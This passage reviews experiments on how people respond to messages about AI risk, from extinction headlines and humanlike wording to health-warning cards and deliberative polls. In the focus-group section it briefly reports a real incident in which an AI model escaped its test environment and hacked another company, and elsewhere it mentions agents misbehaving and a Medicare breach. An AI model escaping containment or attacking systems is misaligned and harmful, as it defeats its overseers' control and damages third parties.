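Experiments on how people react when an AI developer admits a fault seem to be scarce. The nearest evidence comes from public relations research. In 2005 Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people who learned of a company's crisis from the company itself thought the company more credible, but the crisis less severe, than people who learned of it from someone else. A company could therefore confess early to make a serious problem seem smaller, which is O'Neill's worry applied to business.

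*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most publicly acknowledge none. It suggests that companies have little incentive to do so, since those that acknowledge risks gain little credit and may invite criticism because disclosure is not yet normal. This is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement of public reaction. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though they cover different companies and may count different things as acknowledging a risk.

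*Whose Risks Count?* also gives examples of disclosure improving conduct. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. The companies didn't volunteer this information, but both cases suggest that publishing a company's faults can make it more trustworthy even if nobody trusts it more.

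Some of the advice from these experiments should apply to AI developers. Giving a range is better than a vague qualification, and a company that expects its estimate to change should say so at the start. If Anthropic's August report had given a range for how much AI had sped up its research, the company would probably have lost little trust, and its November announcement would have surprised readers less.

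Other findings are riskier to apply to technology companies. Readers of the BBC article rated the government's statisticians 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and technology companies start with much less trust. People who already distrust a company may take an admission as proof that they were right, as the GM food survey would suggest, or they may be pleasantly surprised, as doubtful readers of the balanced texts were.

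The uncertainty about AI risk is also of a different kind. Statisticians can estimate a range for unemployment because they know how they sampled people. Nobody can calculate a comparable range for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and experts disagree about it in public, which is the form of uncertainty that did worst in the experiments. Hiding the disagreement would be dishonest, so people who communicate AI risk candidly may have to accept some loss of credibility.

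Most participants also read only one message, and read it once. Someone who reads all of OpenAI's accounts of its agents misbehaving might conclude that the company is unusually honest or that it can't control its products, and researchers can't predict which from an experiment with a single text.

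## Experiments on messages about AI risk

People who read a short text about the dangers of AI usually view AI more negatively immediately afterwards. Researchers have found this with headlines, news articles and fictional political speeches. They know much less about which warnings work best, whether the effect lasts, and whether the messages improve people's understanding of AI.

People with a stake in the results ran many of these tests. Some hope to build a mass movement for regulation, and one surveyed the audience at a talk about his own book. Academics ran other tests to check a claim that people kept repeating without evidence. The messages often concern existential risk, the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take power away from it.

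### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics such as Hanna and Bender, writing in *Scientific American*, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and that this benefits technology companies.

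Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

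The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no result on that scale.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
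| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harms if they happen, 1–10 | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The researchers registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect, so the significance results in the table are adjusted for the number of tests.

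Extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June with a larger sample. In June, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction. Announcing the result online, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the phrase inappropriate but points out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding.

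However, a rating scale doesn't force participants to choose between risks. They can give both extinction and job loss 9 out of 10, whereas a regulator with 20 inspectors can't assign all of them to both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, considers the political side and judges the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without that talk.

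### Humanlike wording and alarming content

Writers often describe AI models as if they were people, saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics argue that such anthropomorphic language makes AI seem more capable and frightening than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested this. They work at New York University and Boston University and had public research money from the United States and South Korea.

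The researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either the language models behind chatbots or recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon shows each customer. About half read articles that described the systems in humanlike terms. For example, they read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read the same articles without the humanlike wording, and learned instead that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test.

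The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, and for 12 of them the evidence favoured no effect when they combined the two technologies. The evidence on the other outcome, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real effect with how well they fit none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect worth noticing. The study tested only one reading session, so it cannot show what effect years of such language might have.

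Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), of the University of Augsburg, did find that wording affected trust. In their experiment, 862 Germans read a news-style article about AI that communicates science. Readers trusted AI more if the article stressed progress instead of risk. They also trusted it more if the article described AI as a machine rather than in humanlike terms. Humanlike wording may therefore affect whether people trust a chatbot without changing their opinions about who should answer for its mistakes.

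Hou's team also gave 97 people three unedited articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The team wanted to check whether one reading session could change anyone's mind, since otherwise the lack of an effect from wording would mean little.

Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in confidence in testing 37 times better. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. Opinions about whether AI would replace workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is arguably the most important question.

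This part of the study is weaker than the part about wording, because the researchers compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so harsher questions the second time could look like a change of mind. The 718 other readers took the same two surveys, so comparing them with the 97 would have shown how much of the change came from the questions.

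### Fear, hope and support for regulation

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment Johanna Roniger ran for her master's degree at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three said that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

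The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Of its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the strongest support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences among the three could be due to chance. She attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers finding it more credible and partly to their believing that regulation would work. The second explanation makes sense, because someone who thinks disaster is unavoidable has little reason to support a regulator.

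She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter asked whether something other than the emotion might explain the differences, since she used only one article for each mood. The fund Lightspeed Grants paid for the participants. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a smaller pilot with 100 people, in which short explanations of AI risk raised concern and support for regulation. Its author wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, so the result was welcome. A pilot of that size can show little more than that a larger test is worthwhile.

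Economists have run larger experiments on less dramatic dangers. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a text saying that AI saves energy, a text saying that it uses as much energy as whole countries, or no text. People who read no text rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. The favourable text raised the rating by about 21 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by about 29. The unfavourable text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points, though it dealt only with energy.

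The favourable text, about saving energy in buildings, also raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by about 15 points. Opinions about regulation changed much less. On a scale of the same length, the unfavourable text raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points, and the favourable text lowered it by about 4, a drop that could be chance. Average support for regulation was 42 even without any text, so most participants already favoured it.

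Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found something similar among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. To learn why political parties had said so little about AI and automation, in late 2024 they showed some participants an invented politician's statement on the economic effects. Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Most people therefore wanted action without being frightened first, and a frightening message added fairly little.

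### Jobs and children, or extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say openly that they want the public to demand policies that reduce AI's risks, up to and including extinction.

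In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, as the Zurich participants could.

Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. The paper's summary says extinction did worst in every demographic group, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

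Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the ranking of messages: people push away reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and engage best with things that touch their own lives. All three are plausible, but the ranking cannot show which of them, if any, explains it.

A ranking also doesn't show how large a message's effect is. The differences between messages may be small, and the one that came last here might still move people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Three messages also don't represent a theme very well. The score for mental health fell sharply because of a single line, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that line, people would have picked the theme as best about as often as worst. Unlucky wording could have lowered the scores of the extinction messages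 too.

The theme people find most compelling may also not be the one most likely to make them act. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore worry many people but lead few of them to write to Congress.

In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% signed a real one on Change.org when given a link at the end. None of the statements made people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced ones lowered willingness by about 3 points. Most tests of messages about AI measure only what people say they would do.

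Campaigning on jobs and children to prevent extinction also raises a question of candour. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved people like themselves to act, and they recommend talking to everyone else about more immediate concerns. Suppose a mother signs a petition about chatbots and children, then learns that its organisers mainly feared human extinction. She may still want the protection for her children, but she could fairly feel managed rather than informed, much as shoppers felt about unlabelled GM soya. The campaigners would have a better answer for her if they had mentioned both concerns from the start.

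### Company leaders, scientists and a real incident

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that talk of catastrophe does not have to fail. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

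The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of a real case in which an AI model had escaped its test environment and hacked another company. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with that story, and conservatives who had treated catastrophe as guesswork now took it seriously. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

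Engagious gives no figures, names no client and does not say how many people took part. It describes its script as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the goal was persuasion. The two rounds also differed in other ways, any of which could have helped. The August script included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI dehumanises people replaced one that it makes them dumber.

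Even so, the result is easy to believe. Americans have little confidence in the heads of technology companies, and a listener may reasonably wonder why an executive who fears his own product keeps selling it. An incident doesn't depend on his word, and it is better evidence because it shows that a model can break out and attack something without being told to. But it doesn't show that a future model could do so in a way nobody could stop, and a listener who concludes this is going beyond the evidence.

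The focus groups and the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the ranking saw a line about extinction next to a line about jobs, with no preparation. The August groups first heard about problems they already cared about, then about a real event, and only then about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and in 2025 people had no example of loss of control. The August groups had one, but nobody has yet repeated the ranking to see whether the results would change.

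Other tests have varied the messenger more carefully, with less striking results. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts on energy either to a scientist or to a journalist. The unfavourable text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when attributed to the scientist and by 30 when attributed to the journalist. Among the outcomes measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. But neither messenger was selling AI, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react to a warning or a reassurance from its makers.

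Citing experts can backfire. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls, of about 570 Americans in all, that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran mostly out of curiosity. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would destroy or disempower humanity before and after reading one of eleven arguments. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising the estimate, although people who warn about AI often use it.

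One reader of the post suggested a reason. The argument said that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%". The participants' average estimate beforehand was 24%, and half of them had said 11% or more, so most of them would have found 5% reassuring. Communicators can't predict whether a true figure will alarm or calm an audience without knowing what it already believes.

Climate campaigners often stress that nearly all climate scientists agree, and researchers have tried the same approach with AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments. Messages about a scientific consensus made people think scientists agreed more, which in turn made them more hopeful about AI, more favorable toward it, and more willing to support research on it. The effect was indirect and worked through these steps.

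Those messages promoted AI's benefits. Experts have no comparable consensus on catastrophic risk. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median answer to a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. An honest message about expert opinion would have to report this spread, which would probably make it somewhat less credible.

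### Hearing the other side

In the first AI Impacts poll, each argument for worrying about AI came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young left out the counterarguments in the main poll of 500 people. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

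The contrast between the tiny rise and the clear fall is unreliable because the two polls recruited different people at different times, and the first was very small. Grace calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". If the effect is real, it poses a problem for anyone who wants to alarm readers while being fair, because readers may take the mere presence of objections as a sign that the case is weak, whatever the objections are.

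At a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, by contrast, the audience heard objections and grew more worried. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, a co-author of the study and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also the speaker, and he presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, led the conversation afterwards and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. Audience questions followed, and the event took about an hour.

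Of about 180 people present, 89 completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unhindered. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median can exaggerate the change because it depends only on the person in the middle and the answers were grouped. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the researchers counted 40–60% as 50% and 60–80% as 70%, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would have counted as moving 20 points. Of the 89 respondents, 61% gave the same answer both times.

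People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's counterarguments, though they recognise that two people are too few to prove this.

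The event had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of answering the same questions twice among worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, its median estimate of the risk was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, and 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

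Harvard and AI Impacts may have got different results because of which side spoke last. In the poll, the objections appeared below the argument with no reply, whereas Soares could reply to Kestin's. The studies also differed in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of order directly. The best evidence that a message can be fair without losing much of its effect comes from the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. Its balanced statement described both the promise and the danger of AI, and people who read it were still more likely than the control group to want politicians to act.

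### How long the effects last

Nearly all these researchers asked for opinions within minutes of the message, when participants still had the text in mind and some may have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear. In the days and weeks afterwards, participants would forget details and see other messages, including optimistic ones from AI companies. A half-point rise in how likely someone rated extinction may disappear within days.

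Research on climate change offers one of the few follow-ups. *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* describes a survey experiment with 4,319 Americans, some of whom read a statement of what climate scientists agree on. The statement's effect was still evident 26 days later. But "nearly all the scientists agree" is a single fact and easy to remember, and alarm about several possible catastrophes may not last as long.

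Effects could also build up, because people outside experiments see the same message repeatedly. Hou and colleagues raise this possibility for humanlike wording. For extinction warnings, there was little sign of it up to 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues found that about 60% of people polled were concerned about losing control of AI in both 2023 and 2025, despite heavy coverage of expert warnings in between, and that very few people searched online for "AI extinction". Searches about regulating AI rose only when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Perhaps the effect of a single warning fades, or, more simply, most people heard the warnings and weren't convinced.

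### Why worry is not understanding

Two people can read the same article and both move from 2 to 6 on a scale of worry, one because they learned that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do and the other because they are picturing the robots in *Terminator*. An experiment that measures only worry would count the article as equally successful with both.

Participants in several of the experiments may well have misunderstood the message they were given. The August focus groups compared the incident they heard about to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *Terminator*. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the 97 people who read about catastrophe later described an ordinary conversation with a chatbot in more humanlike terms than before. One of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts polls was a dummy. It appeared under the same heading as the others, as a reason to think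 AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so some people evidently called an argument compelling without following it.

Participants in the Zurich experiments rated the impact of existential outcomes, if they were to happen, about the same as the impact of present harms. Taken literally, this means that the end of humanity would be no worse than a rise in misinformation. Participants may have given a high score to anything bad, or answered with how real each danger felt. In either case, we can learn little from the ratings about what they thought would happen.

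Support for a policy is also a poor measure of whether people understand the reasons for it. Engagious found in July that participants backed all six regulations in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They may have had other good reasons, such as privacy or their children's schoolwork. So a poll that found high support for testing AI systems would not show that the public understood why the tests matter.

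People can also learn more about an issue without becoming much more worried. When researchers told people in 27 countries how strongly climate scientists agree, mistaken beliefs about the consensus shrank considerably (*d* = 0.47), while worry barely rose (*d* = 0.05).

How much people feel they know is also a poor guide to what they have learned. The Harvard audience became more confident in its estimates, with the largest gain among people who knew little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that the audience had genuinely updated its beliefs. But in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, readers of every text rated themselves 4 to 5 points out of 100 less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing. They may have learned that the subject was more complicated than they had thought. An hour with a confident speaker, on the other hand, could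 make a newcomer feel well informed whether or not the speaker was right.

Nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe, so researchers can't tell whether an audience that moves from 50% to 57% has moved closer to the truth. They can only test understanding on questions with known answers, such as how a chatbot works or what a company has promised to report. Battiston and colleagues asked one such question and offered a reward for the right answer. Only 24% of people knew that language models work by prediction, rather than by following fixed rules or copying the way the human brain works. Guessing at random among the three would have got 33% right, so many people held a definite but mistaken idea.

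The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a rare attempt to change such ideas. The institute advises American advocacy groups on how to present social issues. It asked 250 people to rate nine statements about AI, such as "AI is designed to search for patterns in data", then gave each person one of five short definitions and asked again. Answers improved on average, and 21% of people said their understanding had changed. Because everyone read a definition, the improvement might have come partly from seeing the statements twice.

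FrameWorks then ran three experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, this time with control groups, to test messages about bias in AI. Some messages explained how biased data lead to biased results and also called for stricter regulation, so if readers' support for regulation rose, it would be unclear whether the explanation or the appeal was responsible. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of existing prejudice. This comparison is a good way to explain one fact about AI.

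The pilot survey also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as understanding AI. It treated "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, though philosophers disagree about that. One of the two definitions that worked best described AI as a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data". That definition fits a spam filter well, but someone who had memorized it would still have been astonished by the news of the Medicare breach in September 2026.

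## Trials that measure understanding: notices, risk cards and citizen panels

The few researchers who have tried to measure what people understand about AI often measure something else instead, such as how confident readers feel or how well they argue a case. Only a handful of trials include a quiz.

### Which failures people notice

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) provide the best baseline in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. In August 2025 they gave each of 960 American adults one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot, many based on real incidents. About half the participants read only what the user was trying to do, such as cook for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong (the chatbot's recipe contained nuts) and judged how likely that was.

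Those who had to think of a failure themselves mostly named faults that users can see on the screen. About 28% mentioned poor answers and 27% false ones. Very few mentioned malicious use, how companies collect training data, or companies' failure to explain what a system can't do. People who did not use AI tools brought up data collection more often, and Li and colleagues think concern about it may be one reason they don't use them.

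When asked about AI's impact in general, people who saw drawbacks mostly mentioned jobs, the environment and the loss of creativity or critical thinking. After reading a scenario, they also thought of injuries, lost money and trouble at work or school. The harms they thought of depended more on the situation than on the fault behind it. Li and colleagues wrote the recipe and quiz scenarios to illustrate the same weakness in reasoning, but the recipe made people think of bodily harm, while the quiz answer, which claimed that no African country begins with K, made them think of false beliefs spreading.

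The survey recorded what came to mind, which is less than what people know. Someone wondering what could go wrong with a recipe has no reason to bring up the copyright in a chatbot's training data. Most scenarios also cast the reader as the user, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept people from thinking of deliberate misuse. The sample was unusual, since 93% already used at least one AI tool. No scenario featured an agent acting on its own, so the survey doesn't show whether people would have foreseen anything like the Medicare breach.

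About half the participants wanted governments or regulators to deal with the harms, and nearly as many wanted AI companies to do it. Some thought users were partly responsible, and one of them thought everyone who uses AI should receive a disclosure about the harm it could cause.

### Telling people what to do about a danger

Chatbots carry a short disclosure, usually some version of "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better when people ask about their health. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the standard notice. The other 384 first read a set of cards. Each card described a risk, showed a sample conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. In one, a user asks how to prepare to start a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. Some people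 read about risks of AI in general and others about risks specific to health. Some also read why the risks arise, for example because a chatbot generates text by probability and often can't trace its sources.

Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the notice (*d* = −0.45). About two-thirds of the notice-only group trusted chatbots more than the typical card reader did. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining the causes seemed to lower it slightly further, but that difference could be chance.

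The researchers had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 among card readers and 3.97 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Research on health warnings offers an explanation. It distinguishes threat, what could happen to you, from efficacy, your belief that you can do something useful about it. "Smoking causes cancer" conveys a threat, and the address of a free quit-smoking clinic adds efficacy. Zhou and colleagues, whose own cards conveyed almost only threat, cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally worked, but worked better with advice on how to respond.

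It is also harder to advise people about chatbots than about cigarettes. A smoker needs one instruction, but a chatbot user has to decide whether to check each answer. She might ask what a word in her test results means, and then whether she can take two medicines together. "AI can make mistakes" applies to both answers, but only the second needs a call to the pharmacist. Many participants wrote that they would now check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

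The cards had different effects on different people. Before the experiment, everyone took a two-question quiz about AI. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest that they knew when to rely on them. The cards brought these people's trust closer to that of the better informed, which is a real gain. But only people who had done well on the quiz became more confident in their decisions, so the warning was most usable for those who needed it least. (Two questions make a crude quiz, and the researchers tried several such comparisons.)

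Whether lower trust is an improvement depends on which answers people stop believing. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. A woman who believes them all will act on 10 mistakes. If a warning makes her reject half the answers at random, she will on average act on only 5 mistakes but lose 45 good answers. Useful advice would help her pick out the 10 wrong ones. Both the warning and the advice would lower her score on a trust scale, so a lower score doesn't show whether she has become better at spotting mistakes. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit of their experiment, in which nobody had to sort good answers from bad.

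Warnings can also be out of date. One participant objected that the chatbot in the examples "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". The sample errors came largely from published lists of risks, and models have improved quickly, so a card that shows old mistakes may make readers trust AI too little or take the card less seriously. Other participants read too much into the cards, including one who took a privacy example to mean that AI could look up a real person's medical records.

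Lessons might do more than warnings, but the evidence is thin. According to earlier research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, short tutorials on machine learning can make people less likely to accept an AI model's output without question, although the effect varies by task and by user. Explanations of an AI model's recommendations, by contrast, have often made people rely on the model more without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Few trials seem to have given ordinary people a lesson or a live demonstration and tested their knowledge before and after, even though several people in Li's survey wanted schools to teach the subject.

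### A one-page card against a full report

Some AI systems have a single purpose, which makes their risks easier to list. The *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, is a one-page summary of such a system. The top gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle describes its benefits, its risks and the measures against them, who is affected, what data it uses and how accurate it is. The bottom lists ways to report a problem, the company's address and any certificates. A code links to the full assessment.

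The designers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, compared the card with a full report on the same system. They tested 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the American population in age, sex and race. Each person used a card for one system and a report for another. One system recognised shoppers' faces at a supermarket checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants had to write an email recommending or opposing the system, with reasons. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

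| Group | Email quality with report | With card | Time with report | With card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public who used the card wrote better emails, and finished sooner, than developers or compliance experts who used the report. Emails for and against a system scored about equally well, so readers could do well by using the information to reach either conclusion. This makes the email task a better test of communication than measuring a rise in worry or support.

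It still isn't a test of knowledge, because the marking scheme gave credit for mentioning risks and the measures against them. The card has a section for these, so a writer could score well by copying its headings into sentences. Some participants also suspected that such a short card must leave things out.

They had a point, because a card can be no more reliable than the assessment it summarises. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's staff survey only by reading more than the public summary. A general chatbot also has no fixed list of purposes to put on a card, because people use it for things as varied as recipes, legal letters and company.

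### Deliberative polls on AI

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, gives a small group much more time with a subject than the few minutes a reader spends on a risk card. The organisers survey a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises earlier research in which participants often changed their opinions and gained measurable knowledge. On complicated policy questions, their views also moved closer to those of people from the opposing party.

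A Norwegian experiment in 2022 applied the method to AI in public services and, for comparison, surveyed people who had not yet taken part or had no discussion. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports that the organisers drew 24,001 people at random and recruited 207. The recruits discussed whether the state should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting, and which prisoners to release on parole. Each discussion group voted on which questions to send to the experts.

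Support for all three uses rose by between 0.85 and 1 point on a 7-point scale, relative to the comparison group. On parole, the average participant moved from slightly against to slightly in favour. People also said they knew more about AI afterwards, but nobody tested their knowledge. The researchers connect the two changes, in line with the deficit model. The experiment shows that taking part raised both support and self-reported knowledge, but not that the knowledge caused the support, because an afternoon with courteous experts might have reassured people without teaching them much.

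Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run the largest series on AI, much of it in partnership with Meta. In 2023 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met in 166 small online groups. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the questions they discussed, such as whether people should be allowed to use chatbots for romantic relationships. In October 2024 about 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 others answered the surveys without discussion. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants learned some facts about AI but still found the technical ones hard.

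The forum of November 2025 gives the clearest figures on learning. It brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI glasses, which Meta sells. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked them multiple-choice questions before and after:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What "frontier AI" means | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
| What a "hallucination" is | 38% | 55% |
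| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

People learned the vocabulary but not much about how language models work. Someone who can define a hallucination but doesn't know that a language model works by predicting text can't explain why a chatbot invents things or guess when it will. The question about data concerns the same gap in understanding that Li and colleagues found. A score as low as 12% also suggests that many people shared a wrong idea or that the question was confusing. The knowledge scores cover only participants, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice.

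In all ten national results from the three forums, more people thought AI had positive effects on their lives after the discussion than before, with increases of 1 to 12 percentage points. The discussion groups in GM Nation?, by contrast, became more worried. This may be because many forum participants already used AI tools, or because they were given a briefing while the GM groups looked for their own reading. Among Americans, 49.8% saw positive effects before the 2023 forum and 47.2% did after the 2025 forum, so opinion fell between forums by more than it rose during them.

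Participants became both more hopeful about AI and firmer about its limits, a combination that a single question about being for or against AI would have missed. Opposition to glasses that start recording automatically rose from 55% to 73%, and support for glasses that record only on the wearer's instruction rose from 73% to 86%. The share who didn't know what they thought about each idea also fell.

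### What those in power did with the results

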